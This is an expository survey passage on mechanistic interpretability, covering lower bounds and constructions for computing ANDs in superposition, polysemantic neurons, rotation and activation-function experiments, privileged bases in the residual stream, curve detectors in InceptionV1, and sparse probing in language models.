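Five neurons can't do it if later layers must read each AND exactly with a linear map. A linear readout of $k$ neurons is a weighted sum of their activations plus a bias, so all possible readouts lie in a space of at most $k+1$ dimensions. The six ANDs and the constant function are linearly independent. To see this, suppose that

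$$c_0 + \sum_{i<j} c_{ij}\,x_i x_j = 0$$

for every input. Turning all inputs off gives $c_0 = 0$, and turning on only $x_i$ and $x_j$ then gives $c_{ij} = 0$. These seven functions need seven dimensions, so $k$ is at least 6.

The proof uses only inputs with at most two entries on, so sparse inputs alone don't save any neurons. The layer also has to tolerate some error. But tolerating error doesn't help much if the inputs are dense. Write $s_i = 2x_i - 1$, which is 1 or $-1$, so that

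$$x_i x_j = \tfrac14\,(1 + s_i + s_j + s_i s_j) .$$

If all input combinations are equally likely, the products $s_i s_j$ are uncorrelated with one another and with the other terms, so $k$ neurons can account for at most $k$ of them. For $N$ ANDs, the average squared error is therefore at least $\tfrac{1}{16}(1 - k/N)$, whatever the neurons compute. With 100 inputs, 4,950 ANDs and 50 neurons, the root-mean-square error is at least 0.249. The formula $(x_i + x_j)/2 - \tfrac14$, which uses no neurons, is always off by exactly 0.25.

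### Fourteen neurons for 28 ANDs

Substantially reducing the number of neurons therefore requires both sparse inputs and some tolerance for error. In one example, eight inputs sit at the corners of a cube, and each of 14 neurons reads four of them. Six neurons read the faces, six read the rectangles formed by pairs of opposite edges, and two read the regular tetrahedra whose corners are corners of the cube. Each neuron adds its four inputs, subtracts 1 and applies a ReLU. Exactly three neurons read both corners of any given pair, and exactly one reads all three corners of any given triple.

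Suppose that at most two inputs are on at a time. The estimate of $x_i \wedge x_j$ is the average activation of the three neurons that receive both inputs, minus $\tfrac16$. If both inputs are on, all three neurons have activation 1 and the estimate is $\tfrac56$. If a different pair is on, at most one of the three neurons is active, so the estimate is $\tfrac16$ or $-\tfrac16$. If fewer than two inputs are on, it is $-\tfrac16$. The error is $\tfrac16$ in every case, so 14 neurons compute all 28 ANDs to within $\tfrac16$. The scheme fails with denser inputs. For example, if all four corners of a face are on, the estimate for a corner on the face and a corner off it is $\tfrac56$, although the correct value is 0.

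Now count the neurons that three different behaviours need, where a circuit contains every neuron that the relevant readouts use.

| What the behaviour depends on | Features | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| One AND, $x_1 \wedge x_2$ | 1 | 3 |
| The seven ANDs that include $x_1$ | 7 | 7 |
| All the ANDs | 28 | 14 |

In the first row, the network spreads one feature over three neurons, so the neuron count is three times too high. Each neuron also receives two other inputs, so the three are not duplicates, and averaging them reduces errors from those other inputs. In the last row, each neuron helps compute six ANDs, since four corners form six pairs, and the neuron count is half the number of features.

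The count in the middle row equals the number of features only because two errors cancel. Each AND uses three neurons, and each neuron serves three of the seven ANDs. A researcher who labelled each neuron with a single AND would therefore be wrong about all seven.

More generally, suppose that a circuit has $n$ neurons and $d$ features, that each feature uses $r$ neurons and that each neuron serves $s$ features. Counting the links between neurons and features in two ways gives $ns = dr$, so

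$$\frac{n}{d} = \frac{r}{s} .$$

A neuron count is therefore correct whenever $r = s$, whether both are 1 or both are 50.

### How far sharing can go

*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) extends the idea to any number of inputs by using random subsets instead of the corners of a cube. The task, Universal AND, is to make the AND of every pair of $m$ inputs linearly readable to within an error $\varepsilon$, when at most a fixed number $s$ of inputs are on. *Compressed Computation* (2025) explains that the readout stands in for whatever uses the ANDs later, such as a linear probe or further layers.

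In a layer of $d$ neurons, each neuron connects to each of the $m$ inputs with probability $p = \log^2 m/\sqrt d$ and has a bias of $-1$. About $p^2 d = \log^4 m$ neurons connect to both inputs in any given pair, and the readout averages their outputs. Errors come mainly from neurons that also connect to a third active input. Only about $p^3 d = \log^6 m/\sqrt d$ neurons connect to any given three inputs, so their share of the average shrinks as the layer gets wider. The error falls below $\varepsilon$ once $d$ is on the order of $\log^8 m/\varepsilon^2$, which is far fewer neurons than the roughly $m^2/2$ pairs when $m$ is very large.

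This advantage appears only when the number of inputs is very large. Shi and colleagues calculate that $\log_2^8 m$ is about 25 billion for a million inputs, compared with 500 billion neurons if each pair has its own. For 1,000 inputs, it is about 97 million, while one neuron per pair takes 499,500. These figures are rough because the theorem doesn't specify constant factors, but the construction isn't a practical design for a layer of ordinary width.

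If the inputs arrive in superposition, the layer must first separate them, and the required width rises to about $\sqrt m/\varepsilon^2$, up to logarithmic factors. Hänni and colleagues also stack such layers, adding layers between them to clean up errors before they accumulate. For a fixed $s$, a deep network of width $d$ can then imitate a logical circuit of width about $d^{1.5}$ on all but a negligible fraction of inputs. Ignoring constants and logarithms, layers of 10,000 neurons could imitate circuit layers of a million logical units. All of this assumes that features are sparse and either on or off, and Hänni and colleagues say that real features may be neither.

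A wide enough layer with random, untrained weights provably makes all pairwise ANDs readable by a linear probe. A successful probe for an AND therefore doesn't show that the network uses it.

In *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, Adler and Shavit (2024) look for the minimum number of neurons needed to compute $m'$ pairwise ANDs. They consider a single architecture whose parameters determine which ANDs it computes and in what order. Each ordered list of ANDs needs different parameters, so the parameters must contain enough bits to distinguish all the lists. For example, four inputs have six possible pairwise ANDs and thus $6 \times 5 \times 4 = 120$ ordered lists of three, so the parameters need at least seven bits.

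In general, the number of bits needed to describe a network that computes $m'$ features grows at least as fast as $m' \log m'$. A network with a fixed number of $n \times n$ weight matrices and a fixed number of bits per weight can store about $n^2$ bits. Computing $m'$ features therefore takes at least about $\sqrt{m' \log m'}$ neurons per layer, so $n$ neurons can compute at most about $n^2/\log n$ features. For $n = 14{,}336$, the width of an MLP layer in Llama 3.1 8B, that expression is about 15 million, or roughly 1,000 features per neuron. Adler and Shavit's bound leaves the constant factor open, and its conversion from bits to neurons assumes square matrices, which Llama's MLPs don't have.

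Adler and Shavit also construct a network that nearly reaches the limit. It uses about $\sqrt{m'}\log m'$ neurons per layer, keeps inputs and outputs in superposition, and gives exact answers when at most two inputs are active. Its readout rounds each value to 0 or 1, which is not linear, so the result is consistent with the proof that exact linear readout needs one neuron per AND. The number of neurons it uses grows exponentially with the number of active inputs. They note that without any limit on the number of active inputs, even modest sharing in a single layer would refute the Orthogonal Vectors Conjecture, a standard assumption in complexity theory.

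Hänni and colleagues' first construction uses fewer neurons than Adler and Shavit's lower bound seems to allow. Shi and colleagues explain that the two results concern different tasks. Universal AND is one fixed function, so its parameters don't have to specify which ANDs to compute, whereas Adler and Shavit's bound covers a family of functions, some of which may need far fewer neurons. Researchers therefore can't use the bound to determine how many features a particular trained network computes, but it does show that a neuron count could understate the number of features by a factor that grows with the layer's width.

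### Shared codes in trained networks

The constructions show that suitable weights exist, but training might never find them. In *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025) trained a network with 16 on/off inputs, 16 ReLU neurons and one output to detect whether any of eight ANDs was true, with each input belonging to exactly one AND. They call the mechanism it learned feature channel coding. The network assigns each AND a set of neurons, called its code, and sends both inputs of the AND to all of them. Each neuron in the code computes approximately $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_i + x_j - b)$, and the output adds up the results.

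The codes were visible directly in the signs of the weights. Among the neurons that push the output towards "true", both inputs of an AND had nearly identical weights. One AND, $x_3 \wedge x_{11}$, had the six-neuron code {0, 4, 6, 10, 12, 15}, while two others had the codes {0, 6, 8, 14} and {6, 8, 9, 10, 15}. Because these codes overlap, the three ANDs occupy nine neurons instead of 15, which is still three times the number of features.

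Neuron 4 responds to four different ANDs. It also activates when $x_3$ and $x_4$ are both on, although the formula doesn't AND them together. The network can still separate this case from a real AND, because the codes for $x_3$ and $x_4$ share only two neurons, while those for $x_3$ and $x_{11}$ share six. Another neuron, which pushes the output towards "false", cancels most of the remaining signal.

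In larger tests with 32 inputs and ANDs of four inputs each, Adler and colleagues found that training errors began when the number of ANDs reached the number of neurons, for layers of 16, 32 and 64 neurons. Trained networks may therefore start making errors far below the theoretical limit of about $n^2/\log n$. The comparison is only rough, because these networks had to report only whether any AND was true.

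Shi and colleagues describe a trained network that did compute more features than it had neurons. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) trained 50 neurons to compute the ReLU of each of 100 sparse features. When they minimised the squared error, the network computed only half the features. When they minimised the fourth power of the error, which penalises large errors more heavily, each feature used five to seven neurons and each neuron helped compute 10 to 12 features. Counting neurons would give about six for one feature and 50 for all 100. To test this encoding, they moved one feature's activation pattern onto another feature's neurons, and the strongest output switched to the second feature in every pair they tried. Sharing neurons made the network's outputs about a fifth too small.

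An earlier experiment on a similar task shows that a low loss is weak evidence that features share neurons. Braun and colleagues (2025) trained a network that beat the best loss possible with one neuron for each of 50 features. According to Shi and colleagues, a later study found that the network had this advantage because the training target accidentally included a linear mixture of the features, and that the advantage disappeared without the mixture.

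### Why polysemantic neurons arise

One explanation for polysemanticity is that a network has more useful features than neurons, so some neurons must represent several. The toy models of Elhage and colleagues support this view, and *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) analyses how loss functions favour such sharing. But the network with 16 neurons and eight ANDs had two neurons for every feature and still became polysemantic, so a shortage of neurons can't be the only cause.

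Another explanation for polysemanticity is chance. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) cites work by Lecomte and colleagues showing that a network's random initial weights can place a neuron near several concepts at once, making it polysemantic even when capacity is sufficient. Training may then strengthen these initial associations.

Adler and colleagues suggest a third possibility, that polysemantic solutions are more common. There are about 500 million ways to give each of eight features its own neuron out of 16, but about $10^{29}$ ways to give each feature a code of five neurons if codes may overlap. Many of these codes would overlap too much to work, but training may still be far more likely to reach a shared solution than one with dedicated neurons. They present this as a hypothesis and call for more evidence.

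Neurons can also be polysemantic without superposition. If two features lie at right angles to each other but at 45 degrees to two neuron axes, both neurons respond to both features, although there are as many neurons as features. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) also warns that a neuron that seems polysemantic may be responding to one word form with several meanings.

These explanations predict different effects of widening a network while keeping its task the same. If limited capacity is the cause, features should stop sharing neurons once there are enough of them, and neuron counts should approach the number of features. A language model might have to be much wider before this happens, because extra neurons could go to ever rarer features. Elhage and colleagues note that language models contain information about people whose names probably occur less than once in a million tokens.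 Counts for common, important features might stop changing first, since these features were the first to get their own neurons in the absolute-value experiment.

If features share neurons by accident, sharing should decline only gradually as neurons are added. In a simple model, each of 100 features starts on one randomly chosen neuron and stays there. With $n$ neurons, the expected number of feature pairs sharing a neuron is then $4{,}950/n$. That is about 50 pairs with 100 neurons, five with 1,000 and one with roughly 5,000, so some counts would remain too low even when neurons greatly outnumber features.

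If training finds shared solutions because there are more of them, features might stay spread over several neurons however wide the layer is. Five-neuron codes outnumber dedicated assignments by a factor of about $10^{20}$ with 16 neurons and about $10^{31}$ with 32. Neuron counts in wide networks would then tend to be too high.

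## Experiments that rotate the axes or change the activation function

The symmetry argument shows that a layer's neuron axes differ from rotated ones, but not that training aligns features with the neuron axes. Researchers have tested whether it does by comparing neurons with random directions in trained networks, and by training networks with unusual activation functions to see which directions the activations align with.

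### Neurons and random directions in vision models

By 2013, researchers were already interpreting hidden units by looking at the images that activated them most. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) tried the same method on random directions. Let $\phi(x)$ be a layer's activations for image $x$. For unit $i$, they picked the held-out images with the largest $\phi_i(x)$, and for a random direction $v$, those with the largest $v \cdot \phi(x)$. They did this with AlexNet, an image classifier, and with a small network trained on handwritten digits.

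The images in each group resembled one another, whether the group came from a unit or a random direction. For example, the images for one unit tended to show digits with a round lower stroke, and those for one random direction tended to show digits with a loop at the lower left. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that neurons are no better than random directions for finding meaning in a layer. But they judged the images by eye, without a score, and showed only a few examples of each kind.

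Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, replaced this visual judgement with a score. They assembled images with labels for more than a thousand concepts, including colours, textures, parts and objects, most of them marked pixel by pixel. A convolutional unit has an activation at every position in an image, so they could mark the places where it was unusually active (the top 0.5 per cent across the dataset) and compare them with the labels. The score for unit $k$ and concept $c$ is the overlap

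$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{|M_k \cap L_c|}{|M_k \cup L_c|} ,$$

where $M_k$ is the set of marked pixels and $L_c$ the set of pixels labelled $c$. A unit with a score above 0.04 counted as a detector for its best-matching concept. The layer's total was the number of different concepts that had a detector.

They then rotated the activations of the 256-unit fifth convolutional layer in an AlexNet trained to recognise scenes. After a random rotation $Q$, 80 per cent fewer concepts had a detector in the layer. They also applied partial rotations $Q^{\alpha}$, with $\alpha$ from 0 (no rotation) to 1 (full rotation), and the number of concepts with a detector fell as the rotation grew. The rotated activations contain the same information as the originals, since the next layer could undo $Q$ and the network would classify every image as before. So the layer's accuracy does not by itself explain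 why its units match concepts.

The 80 per cent figure is based on a count of units that pass a threshold, so a unit whose score falls from 0.05 to 0.03 no longer counts as a detector, although its alignment has only weakened. The threshold is also low. If a unit marks 1,000 pixels and 2,000 pixels show lamps, an overlap of 120 pixels is enough for the unit to count as a lamp detector, even though 88 per cent of the pixels it marks show something else. The experiment shows that neuron axes match concepts much better than random axes do, but not that each neuron has one meaning.

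The two studies reached seemingly contradictory results using tests of very different difficulty. Szegedy and colleagues tested whether the top few images had something in common. Random directions pass this test easily because a trained network gives similar images similar activations, so the images farthest along any direction are likely to resemble one another. Bau and colleagues tested whether a unit's strong responses across a whole dataset coincided with one concept from a fixed list. Random directions did much worse on this test.

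Later vision work supports the second result. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017) reports that rotation significantly reduced interpretability in both networks tested. For most concepts, the best single unit was a better match than the best direction in the rotated layer. However, *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) reports that directions from a sparse autoencoder, a wide network that represents each activation vector with a few learned features, scored as more interpretable than neurons. Directions from K-means, a simple clustering method, scored higher still.

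Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023), in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, rotated a layer before its activation function instead of after it. They started with a network that classified small photographs with 92 per cent accuracy, rotated the first layer's values, froze that layer and retrained all the later ones. They repeated this for each subsequent layer. Retraining could not undo the rotations, and the error rose about as much as if the frozen layers had kept random, untrained weights. This confirms in a real network that the activation function ties the weights to particular axes. It is weaker evidence about features, because a rotation would disrupt the fit between weights and activation function even if every feature were spread over many neurons.

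Brown and colleagues also asked whether separate training runs produce the same neurons. They paired the neurons of two networks one to one to make their activations as similar as possible. The similarity hardly changed when they made the networks up to 32 times wider, and for all but the narrowest networks it was lower than the similarity between two untrained networks. Features may therefore favour the neuron axes even if no single way of dividing them among neurons is correct, and a mechanism's neuron count could vary from one training run to another.

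Even so, separately trained networks have some similarity at the level of single units. *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) reports that Khosla and colleagues found that vision and audio networks match one another better along their original axes than along rotated ones. The overall similarity could still be low, as long as rotated axes match even less well. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) attributes such shared axes to the constraints of the task.

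### Random-direction baselines in language models

An experiment with BERT, an early language model from Google, shows how easily people find patterns in top-activating examples. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) put together groups of ten sentences. Some groups contained the sentences that scored highest on a coordinate of the model's final vector, some contained those that scored highest on a random direction, and some contained sentences picked at random. Two annotators looked for a pattern in each group without knowing whether its sentences were top-scoring or random. Both found a pattern in 80 per cent of the 25 coordinate groups, 82 per cent of the 33 random-direction groups and 14 per cent of the 29 groups of random sentences.

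The patterns also depended on the dataset. In a dataset from Quora, the top sentences for coordinate 221 were questions about the meaning of songs, but in one from Wikipedia they were descriptions of historical events with dates. On average, a coordinate showed 2.5 different patterns across four datasets. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this partly to BERT placing similar sentences close together, which is also a likely reason why random directions looked meaningful to Szegedy and colleagues. BERT's final vector has no activation function acting on its coordinates, so the equal results for coordinates and random directions are not evidence against MLP neurons. But they do show that a pattern in a unit's top examples is weak evidence that the unit is meaningful, even if the unit is an MLP neuron.

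Automated interpretability scores are a stricter test, because a description has to predict activations on new text. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, used the following procedure:

1. Show GPT-4 five text fragments that strongly activate a direction, with the activation at each token, and ask it for an explanation.
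2. Give the explanation to GPT-3.5 and ask it to predict the activations on ten other fragments, five with strong activations and five chosen at random.
3. Take the correlation between predicted and actual activations as the score.

They compared five kinds of direction in the residual stream of Pythia-70M, a small open language model: its coordinates, random directions, principal components, independent components and the features of a sparse autoencoder. Principal components are the perpendicular directions along which activations vary most, and independent components are those along which activations look least like a bell curve. The coordinates were no more interpretable than random directions. Independent components scored best among the alternatives to the autoencoder. The autoencoder's features scored far higher in the early layers, but scored about the same as independent components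 in layer 4 and had almost no advantage in the last layer.

Cunningham and colleagues report mixed results for MLP activations, where the neuron axes do have an activation function. Many of the autoencoder's features were more interpretable than the neurons, but many others never activated. Outside the early layers, a dictionary with twice as many features as neurons could have fewer than half of its features active enough to score. So the autoencoder did not fully replace the neurons. The interpretability scores are also biased, because half of the test fragments are ones with strong activations. Scores based only on random fragments were much lower for every kind of direction, although the autoencoder's features still scored highest.

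### Softmax linear units

All these studies compare directions within networks that have ordinary activation functions. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, trained transformers with a new function that they designed to push features onto neurons. The softmax linear unit, or SoLU, is

$$\mathrm{SoLU}(z)_i = z_i\,\frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}} .$$

The fraction lies between 0 and 1 and is largest for the neuron with the largest input, so strongly active neurons suppress the others. In a layer with four neurons, SoLU maps a feature on one axis, such as $(4, 0, 0, 0)$, to about $(3.8, 0, 0, 0)$, preserving 95 per cent of its length. It maps a feature of the same length spread evenly over the four neurons, $(2, 2, 2, 2)$, to $(0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5)$, preserving only 25 per cent.

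Elhage and colleagues compared SoLU models with standard ones at five sizes, from one layer to 64 layers (about 50 billion parameters). They drew 60 random neurons from each model, 600 in all. For each neuron, a researcher on the team spent a minute or two looking at text that strongly activated it, without knowing which model the neuron came from. A neuron counted as interpretable if a single rule explained at least 80 per cent of its strongest activations.

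In the models with up to 40 layers, SoLU raised the share of interpretable neurons from about 35 per cent to about 60 per cent. At 64 layers, the share was 33 per cent in the standard model and 42 per cent with SoLU. With 60 neurons assessed per model, a nine-point gap is about one standard error and could easily be chance, but a 25-point gap at each of four sizes could not. Elhage and colleagues suggest that neurons in the largest model may represent more sophisticated concepts, which take longer than two minutes to recognise.

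SoLU by itself made the models perform like standard ones 30 to 50 per cent smaller, and the loss was greater in larger models. Adding a layer normalisation step after SoLU removed this loss, and the resulting models performed like standard ones between 5 per cent smaller and 5 per cent larger. All the interpretability figures above are for models with this extra step. A 16-layer model with the normalisation but not SoLU scored about halfway between the standard model and the one with both, so the activation function may not account for the whole gain in interpretability.

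The normalisation also lets features that are spread over many neurons get past SoLU. SoLU shrinks an activation vector whose features are spread out in this way, but the normalisation then rescales every vector to a standard size, which enlarges it again. Elhage and colleagues suspected that the models had two groups of features, one aligned with neurons and easy to see, the other spread out and hidden in small activations. To check this, one of them sorted about a thousand examples for a neuron that seemed to respond to the words "left" and "right". After the normalisation, weak activations were much more likely to come from unrelated text. This is what one would expect if other features were hidden in them, but he wasn't blind to the condition and tested only one neuron.

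The algebra gives another reason for caution. SoLU divides every neuron's value at a token by the same sum, and the normalisation cancels any common factor, so

$$\mathrm{LN}(\mathrm{SoLU}(z)) = \mathrm{LN}(z\,e^{z}) ,$$

where LN is the normalisation and $z\,e^{z}$ acts on each neuron separately. The model therefore computes the same function as one with an ordinary elementwise activation. The division changes only the numbers that the evaluators saw, by lowering a neuron's activation wherever other neurons are strongly active. Some of the improvement may thus come from which pieces of text rank highest for a neuron, and not from a change in what the neuron does.

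Elhage and colleagues later warned that they no longer saw the share of neurons that look interpretable when strongly active as a good guide for designing monosemantic models. A neuron can have one meaning when it is strongly active and several when it is weakly active, especially in a model whose design favours clean strong activations. The same objection applies to neuron counts, because a description based on strong activations could fit every neuron in a circuit and still miss part of what those neurons contribute.

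The experiment is also indirect evidence for superposition. Performance dropped when SoLU penalised features spread across several neurons and recovered when the normalisation allowed them again, as we would expect if the models depend on such features. Elhage and colleagues call this evidence circumstantial.

### Activation functions with other axes

SoLU encourages activations to align more strongly with the usual neuron axes. A more direct test of the activation function's role is to give it different axes and see whether the activations align with those instead. Bird (2025), in *The Spotlight Resonance Method*, ran this test in small autoencoders, networks that compress and reconstruct images. In one example, the activation function applied tanh along 48 chosen directions in a layer of 24 neurons, so most of its axes differed from the neuron axes.

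Bird measured where the activation vectors lay by sweeping a cone around the plane containing each pair of chosen directions and recording the fraction of vectors within about 26 degrees of the cone's centre. After training, this fraction peaked when the cone pointed along a chosen direction or its opposite. Untrained networks had no such peaks. When the activation function used other axes, the vectors did not cluster around the ordinary neuron axes.

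Bird removed several other possible causes. The layer he measured had no activation function directly before it, so the function could not have squeezed the vectors into clusters directly, and training must have produced weights that cluster them. He also avoided normalisation layers and trained with plain gradient descent with momentum, which treats all directions alike. This is good evidence that the activation function causes the alignment, at least in small networks trained on digits and small photographs. But the size of the peaks varied widely between planes, which suggests the vectors clustered around only some of the chosen directions. A cluster around an axis also doesn't by itself mean that the axis represents one feature.

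*Emergence of Quantised Representations Isolated to Anisotropic Functions* (2025) continues this work by comparing activation functions with different symmetries. It links the clustering to functions that treat some directions differently from others. A function can be nonlinear without doing so. For example,

$$f(z) = \tanh(|z|)\,\frac{z}{|z|}$$

changes the length of a vector but not its direction, so rotating before or after it gives the same result, $f(Rz) = Rf(z)$. In a layer with this function, neurons would be as arbitrary as in a linear layer. *Isotropic Activation Functions Enable Deindividuated Neurons and Adaptive Topologies* (2026) uses functions of this kind to build networks whose number of neurons can change. So the privileged basis depends on a function that works coordinate by coordinate, and nonlinearity alone is not enough.

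### Special coordinates in the residual stream

Unlike MLP neurons, the coordinates of the residual stream have no activation function acting on them. Tim Dettmers found that in large transformers, certain residual-stream coordinates hold values up to 20 times as large as any other. This would be unexpected if features pointed in random directions, because each feature would then be spread thinly over all the coordinates. In *Privileged bases in the transformer residual stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah looked for the cause, using a model with 200 million parameters and 1,280 such coordinates. In a typical layer, between 20 and 60 of them sometimes took extreme values.

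They measured the effect with kurtosis, the average fourth power of the deviations from the mean divided by the square of the variance. The coordinates of a randomly oriented vector follow a bell curve, which has a kurtosis of 3. If one of 1,280 such coordinates had the value 20 and the rest had a standard deviation of 1, the kurtosis would be about 74. The trained model's kurtosis was far above 3, and randomly rotating its activations reduced it to almost exactly 3.

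Layer normalisation was one possible cause of the extreme values. It subtracts the average of the coordinates and scales each one separately, so it depends slightly on the axes. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah replaced it with a version that does not depend on which perpendicular axes are used. The extreme values remained and were, if anything, more pronounced.

Another possible cause was the limited precision of computer arithmetic. Adding a large number to a small one loses digits, and keeping them in separate coordinates would avoid this. The researchers rotated the trained model's residual stream and adjusted its weights to match, and the loss barely changed. They then trained new models with fixed random rotations between the stream and the layers. These models performed as well as the original, although the stream's kurtosis was almost exactly 3. The extreme values reappeared in the layers'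 own coordinates when all layers shared one rotation, but only small traces remained when each read and write had its own. Transformers therefore don't need special coordinates to work well, and the extreme values seem to build up when many layers share the same axes.

This left Adam, the optimiser that adjusted the weights during training, as the remaining possible cause. Plain gradient descent moves the weights in proportion to the gradient, so its steps don't depend on the choice of axes. Adam divides each weight's update by a running estimate of the size of that weight's gradients. For example, if the gradient for two weights is $(10, 1)$, Adam's first step changes both by the same amount. In coordinates rotated so that the first axis lies along the gradient, the step would follow the gradient exactly. The direction of Adam's step therefore depends on the axes, but the only evidence that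 Adam was the cause was that the other candidates had been ruled out.

Caples and Neuhaus (2024), in *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, directly tested whether Adam causes a privileged basis. They trained the same 12-million-parameter transformer on short children's stories, once with Adam and once with gradient descent with momentum. They used such a small model because gradient descent needed about 16 times as many steps as Adam to reach the same loss. Excess kurtosis, which is kurtosis minus 3, rose above 100 with Adam and stayed near zero with gradient descent. This is strong evidence that Adam caused the extreme values in this model, though Caples and Neuhaus do not settle how it aligns features with the coordinates.

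A coordinate can take extreme values without being a good unit of explanation. Cunningham and colleagues found residual-stream coordinates no easier to interpret than random directions. De Varda and colleagues found a consistent but tiny advantage for the original axes. For each coordinate in one model's hidden states, they looked for the best-matching coordinate in another model and measured the correlation on new sentences. The correlation averaged 0.27 along the original axes and 0.25 after a random rotation, which correspond to roughly 7 and 6 per cent of the variance. The difference was positive in all 12 pairs of models. The original axes also matched human brain responses and linguistic features better than randomly rotated ones, but an optimised rotation did better still. De Varda and colleagues call the axes "partially canonical".

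Adam also scales each weight's update separately in MLP layers, so it too could favour the neuron axes there. Bird's autoencoders show that an activation function can align activations without Adam. But in a language model trained with Adam, the activation function and the optimizer both favour the same MLP axes, so finding features on neurons doesn't show how much each contributed.

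## Studies that read neurons one at a time

Rotation experiments show that features tend to line up with neuron axes, but not how closely. Researchers have examined individual neurons to see how many neurons represent one feature and how many features share one neuron. They first did this by hand in image classifiers and later automated it in language models.

### The curve detectors of InceptionV1

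Some of the most closely studied neurons belong to InceptionV1, an image classifier from Google. It is a convolutional network in which a ReLU acts on each neuron separately, as in an MLP.

Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020), in *Curve Detectors*, argue that ten neurons in a layer called 3b detect curves. Each neuron prefers curves at one orientation and responds less as the curve turns away from it. They tested this in several ways:

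- They adjusted images step by step to make a neuron as active as possible. The result was always a curve, even when they rewarded the procedure for producing varied images.
- One of them sorted more than 800 photographs by hand, without seeing the activations, into curves, imperfect curves, curves facing another way and unrelated images. The photographs came from every level of activation of one neuron, 3b:379. The strongest activations matched the curves, and weaker ones matched the imperfect curves.
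- They rotated photographs that activated one neuron. As its activation faded, that of the neuron for the next orientation rose.
- They drew artificial curves, some of which raised the activation to 24 standard deviations above its average. Sharp angles had a weaker effect, and colour and brightness made little difference.

Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021), in *Curve Circuits*, then built replacement neurons by setting the weights by hand, following their account of how the network detects curves. The replacements responded approximately as the originals did to drawn curves of many radii and orientations. This is a stricter test than describing a neuron, because a wrong account of the algorithm would probably have produced neurons that behaved differently. But tests on drawn curves can't reveal whether a neuron rarely responds to something else in photographs. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues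 (2020), in *Zoom In*, accept that such responses could exist, but say the evidence shows they must be rare or weak.

A circuit that needs curves at every orientation would include all ten curve detectors. Their weights are roughly rotated versions of one another, so one algorithm and a list of ten angles can explain the whole family, which is much shorter than ten separate descriptions. The neuron count therefore overstates the length of the explanation, even if every neuron has exactly one meaning.

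Edge detectors in the network's first layer inflate the count in a similar way. According to *A guided tour of the first five layers of InceptionV1*, they nearly always come in pairs with opposite weights, because a single detector misses edges at some positions and its negative detects the edges it misses.

The number ten is also too low because counting only the clean curve neurons misses part of the network's curve detection. Cammarata and colleagues noticed gaps in the orientations that the ten neurons cover. Neurons that respond to two orientations help fill these gaps. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) reports more curve detectors outside the known family, found using sparse autoencoders. It also reports that some neurons that had seemed uninterpretable help represent interpretable features.

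### Polysemantic and multimodal neurons in vision models

Other neurons in InceptionV1 have several unrelated meanings. Olah and colleagues describe one, 4e:55, that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Images optimised to activate it contained whiskers and eyes, furry legs or shiny car fronts, but not a mixture, which suggests that the neuron isn't detecting some subtle shape they share. Such neurons make connections hard to interpret, because a single weight between two neurons with five meanings each stands for 25 possible relations between features.

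In the same network, the neuron count for a single feature can depend on the layer. In layer 4c, one neuron detects cars by responding to windows above wheels. In the next layer, the network spreads the car feature over several neurons that mainly detect dogs.

Similar neurons exist in other classifiers. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) cites examples that Dreyer and colleagues found in ResNet50 in 2024, including one neuron that responds to both lipstick and wild boars and another that responds to both hedge mazes and toy-sized terriers. These examples don't show how common such neurons are, but a score defined in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) could help. The method groups a neuron's example images, represents each group as a direction in a space of meanings, and gives a higher score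 the more those directions differ.

Sometimes it is unclear whether a neuron has one meaning or several. OpenAI's *Multimodal neurons* describes a neuron in CLIP, a model that matches images with text. The neuron responds to pictures of spiders, the written word "spider" and the comic-book hero Spider-Man, so a researcher could count it as one feature or as three. OpenAI found most neurons in one version of CLIP easy to interpret, but often only as a loose theme like this.

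How the rest of the network uses a neuron can help decide whether the different inputs that activate it count as one feature. One CLIP neuron responds both to piggy banks and to the text "\$\$\$". By activating it with this text, OpenAI made the model classify a picture of a dog as a piggy bank. The model evidently did not distinguish the text from the object in this classification, which is a reason to count them as one feature. Cat faces and car fronts also produce the same kind of signal in neuron 4e:55, but later layers can use other neurons to distinguish them.

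CLIP can also recognise things for which no single neuron seems responsible. It often identifies photographs taken in San Francisco, sometimes down to the neighbourhood, but OpenAI could not find a San Francisco neuron. The concept did not seem to break down into neurons for "California" and "city" either. A list of neuron meanings can therefore leave out things the network can recognise, even if most neurons have clear meanings.

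### Sparse probing in language models

Instead of starting from a neuron and looking for its meaning, one can start from a feature and look for its neurons. A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property of the input from a network's activations. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, restricted their probes to at most $k$ neurons of one MLP layer:

$$\hat z = 1 \ \text{ if } \ \beta_0 + \sum_{i \in S} \beta_i h_i > 0, \ \text{ otherwise } 0, \qquad |S| \le k .$$

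Here $S$ is the chosen set of neurons, and training determines the weights $\beta_i$. To choose $S$, they first kept the neurons whose average activation differed most between texts with and without the feature. They then trained a probe, dropped the neurons with the smallest weights and retrained, and repeated this until $k$ fell from 256 to 1. For small $k$, they could also use an optimisation method that provably finds the best subset of the neurons kept in the first step.

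They searched for more than 100 features in seven Pythia models, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The features included programming languages, parts of speech and facts about people. The score for each probe combined precision, the share of its positive predictions that are right, with recall, the share of true cases that it finds:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} .$$

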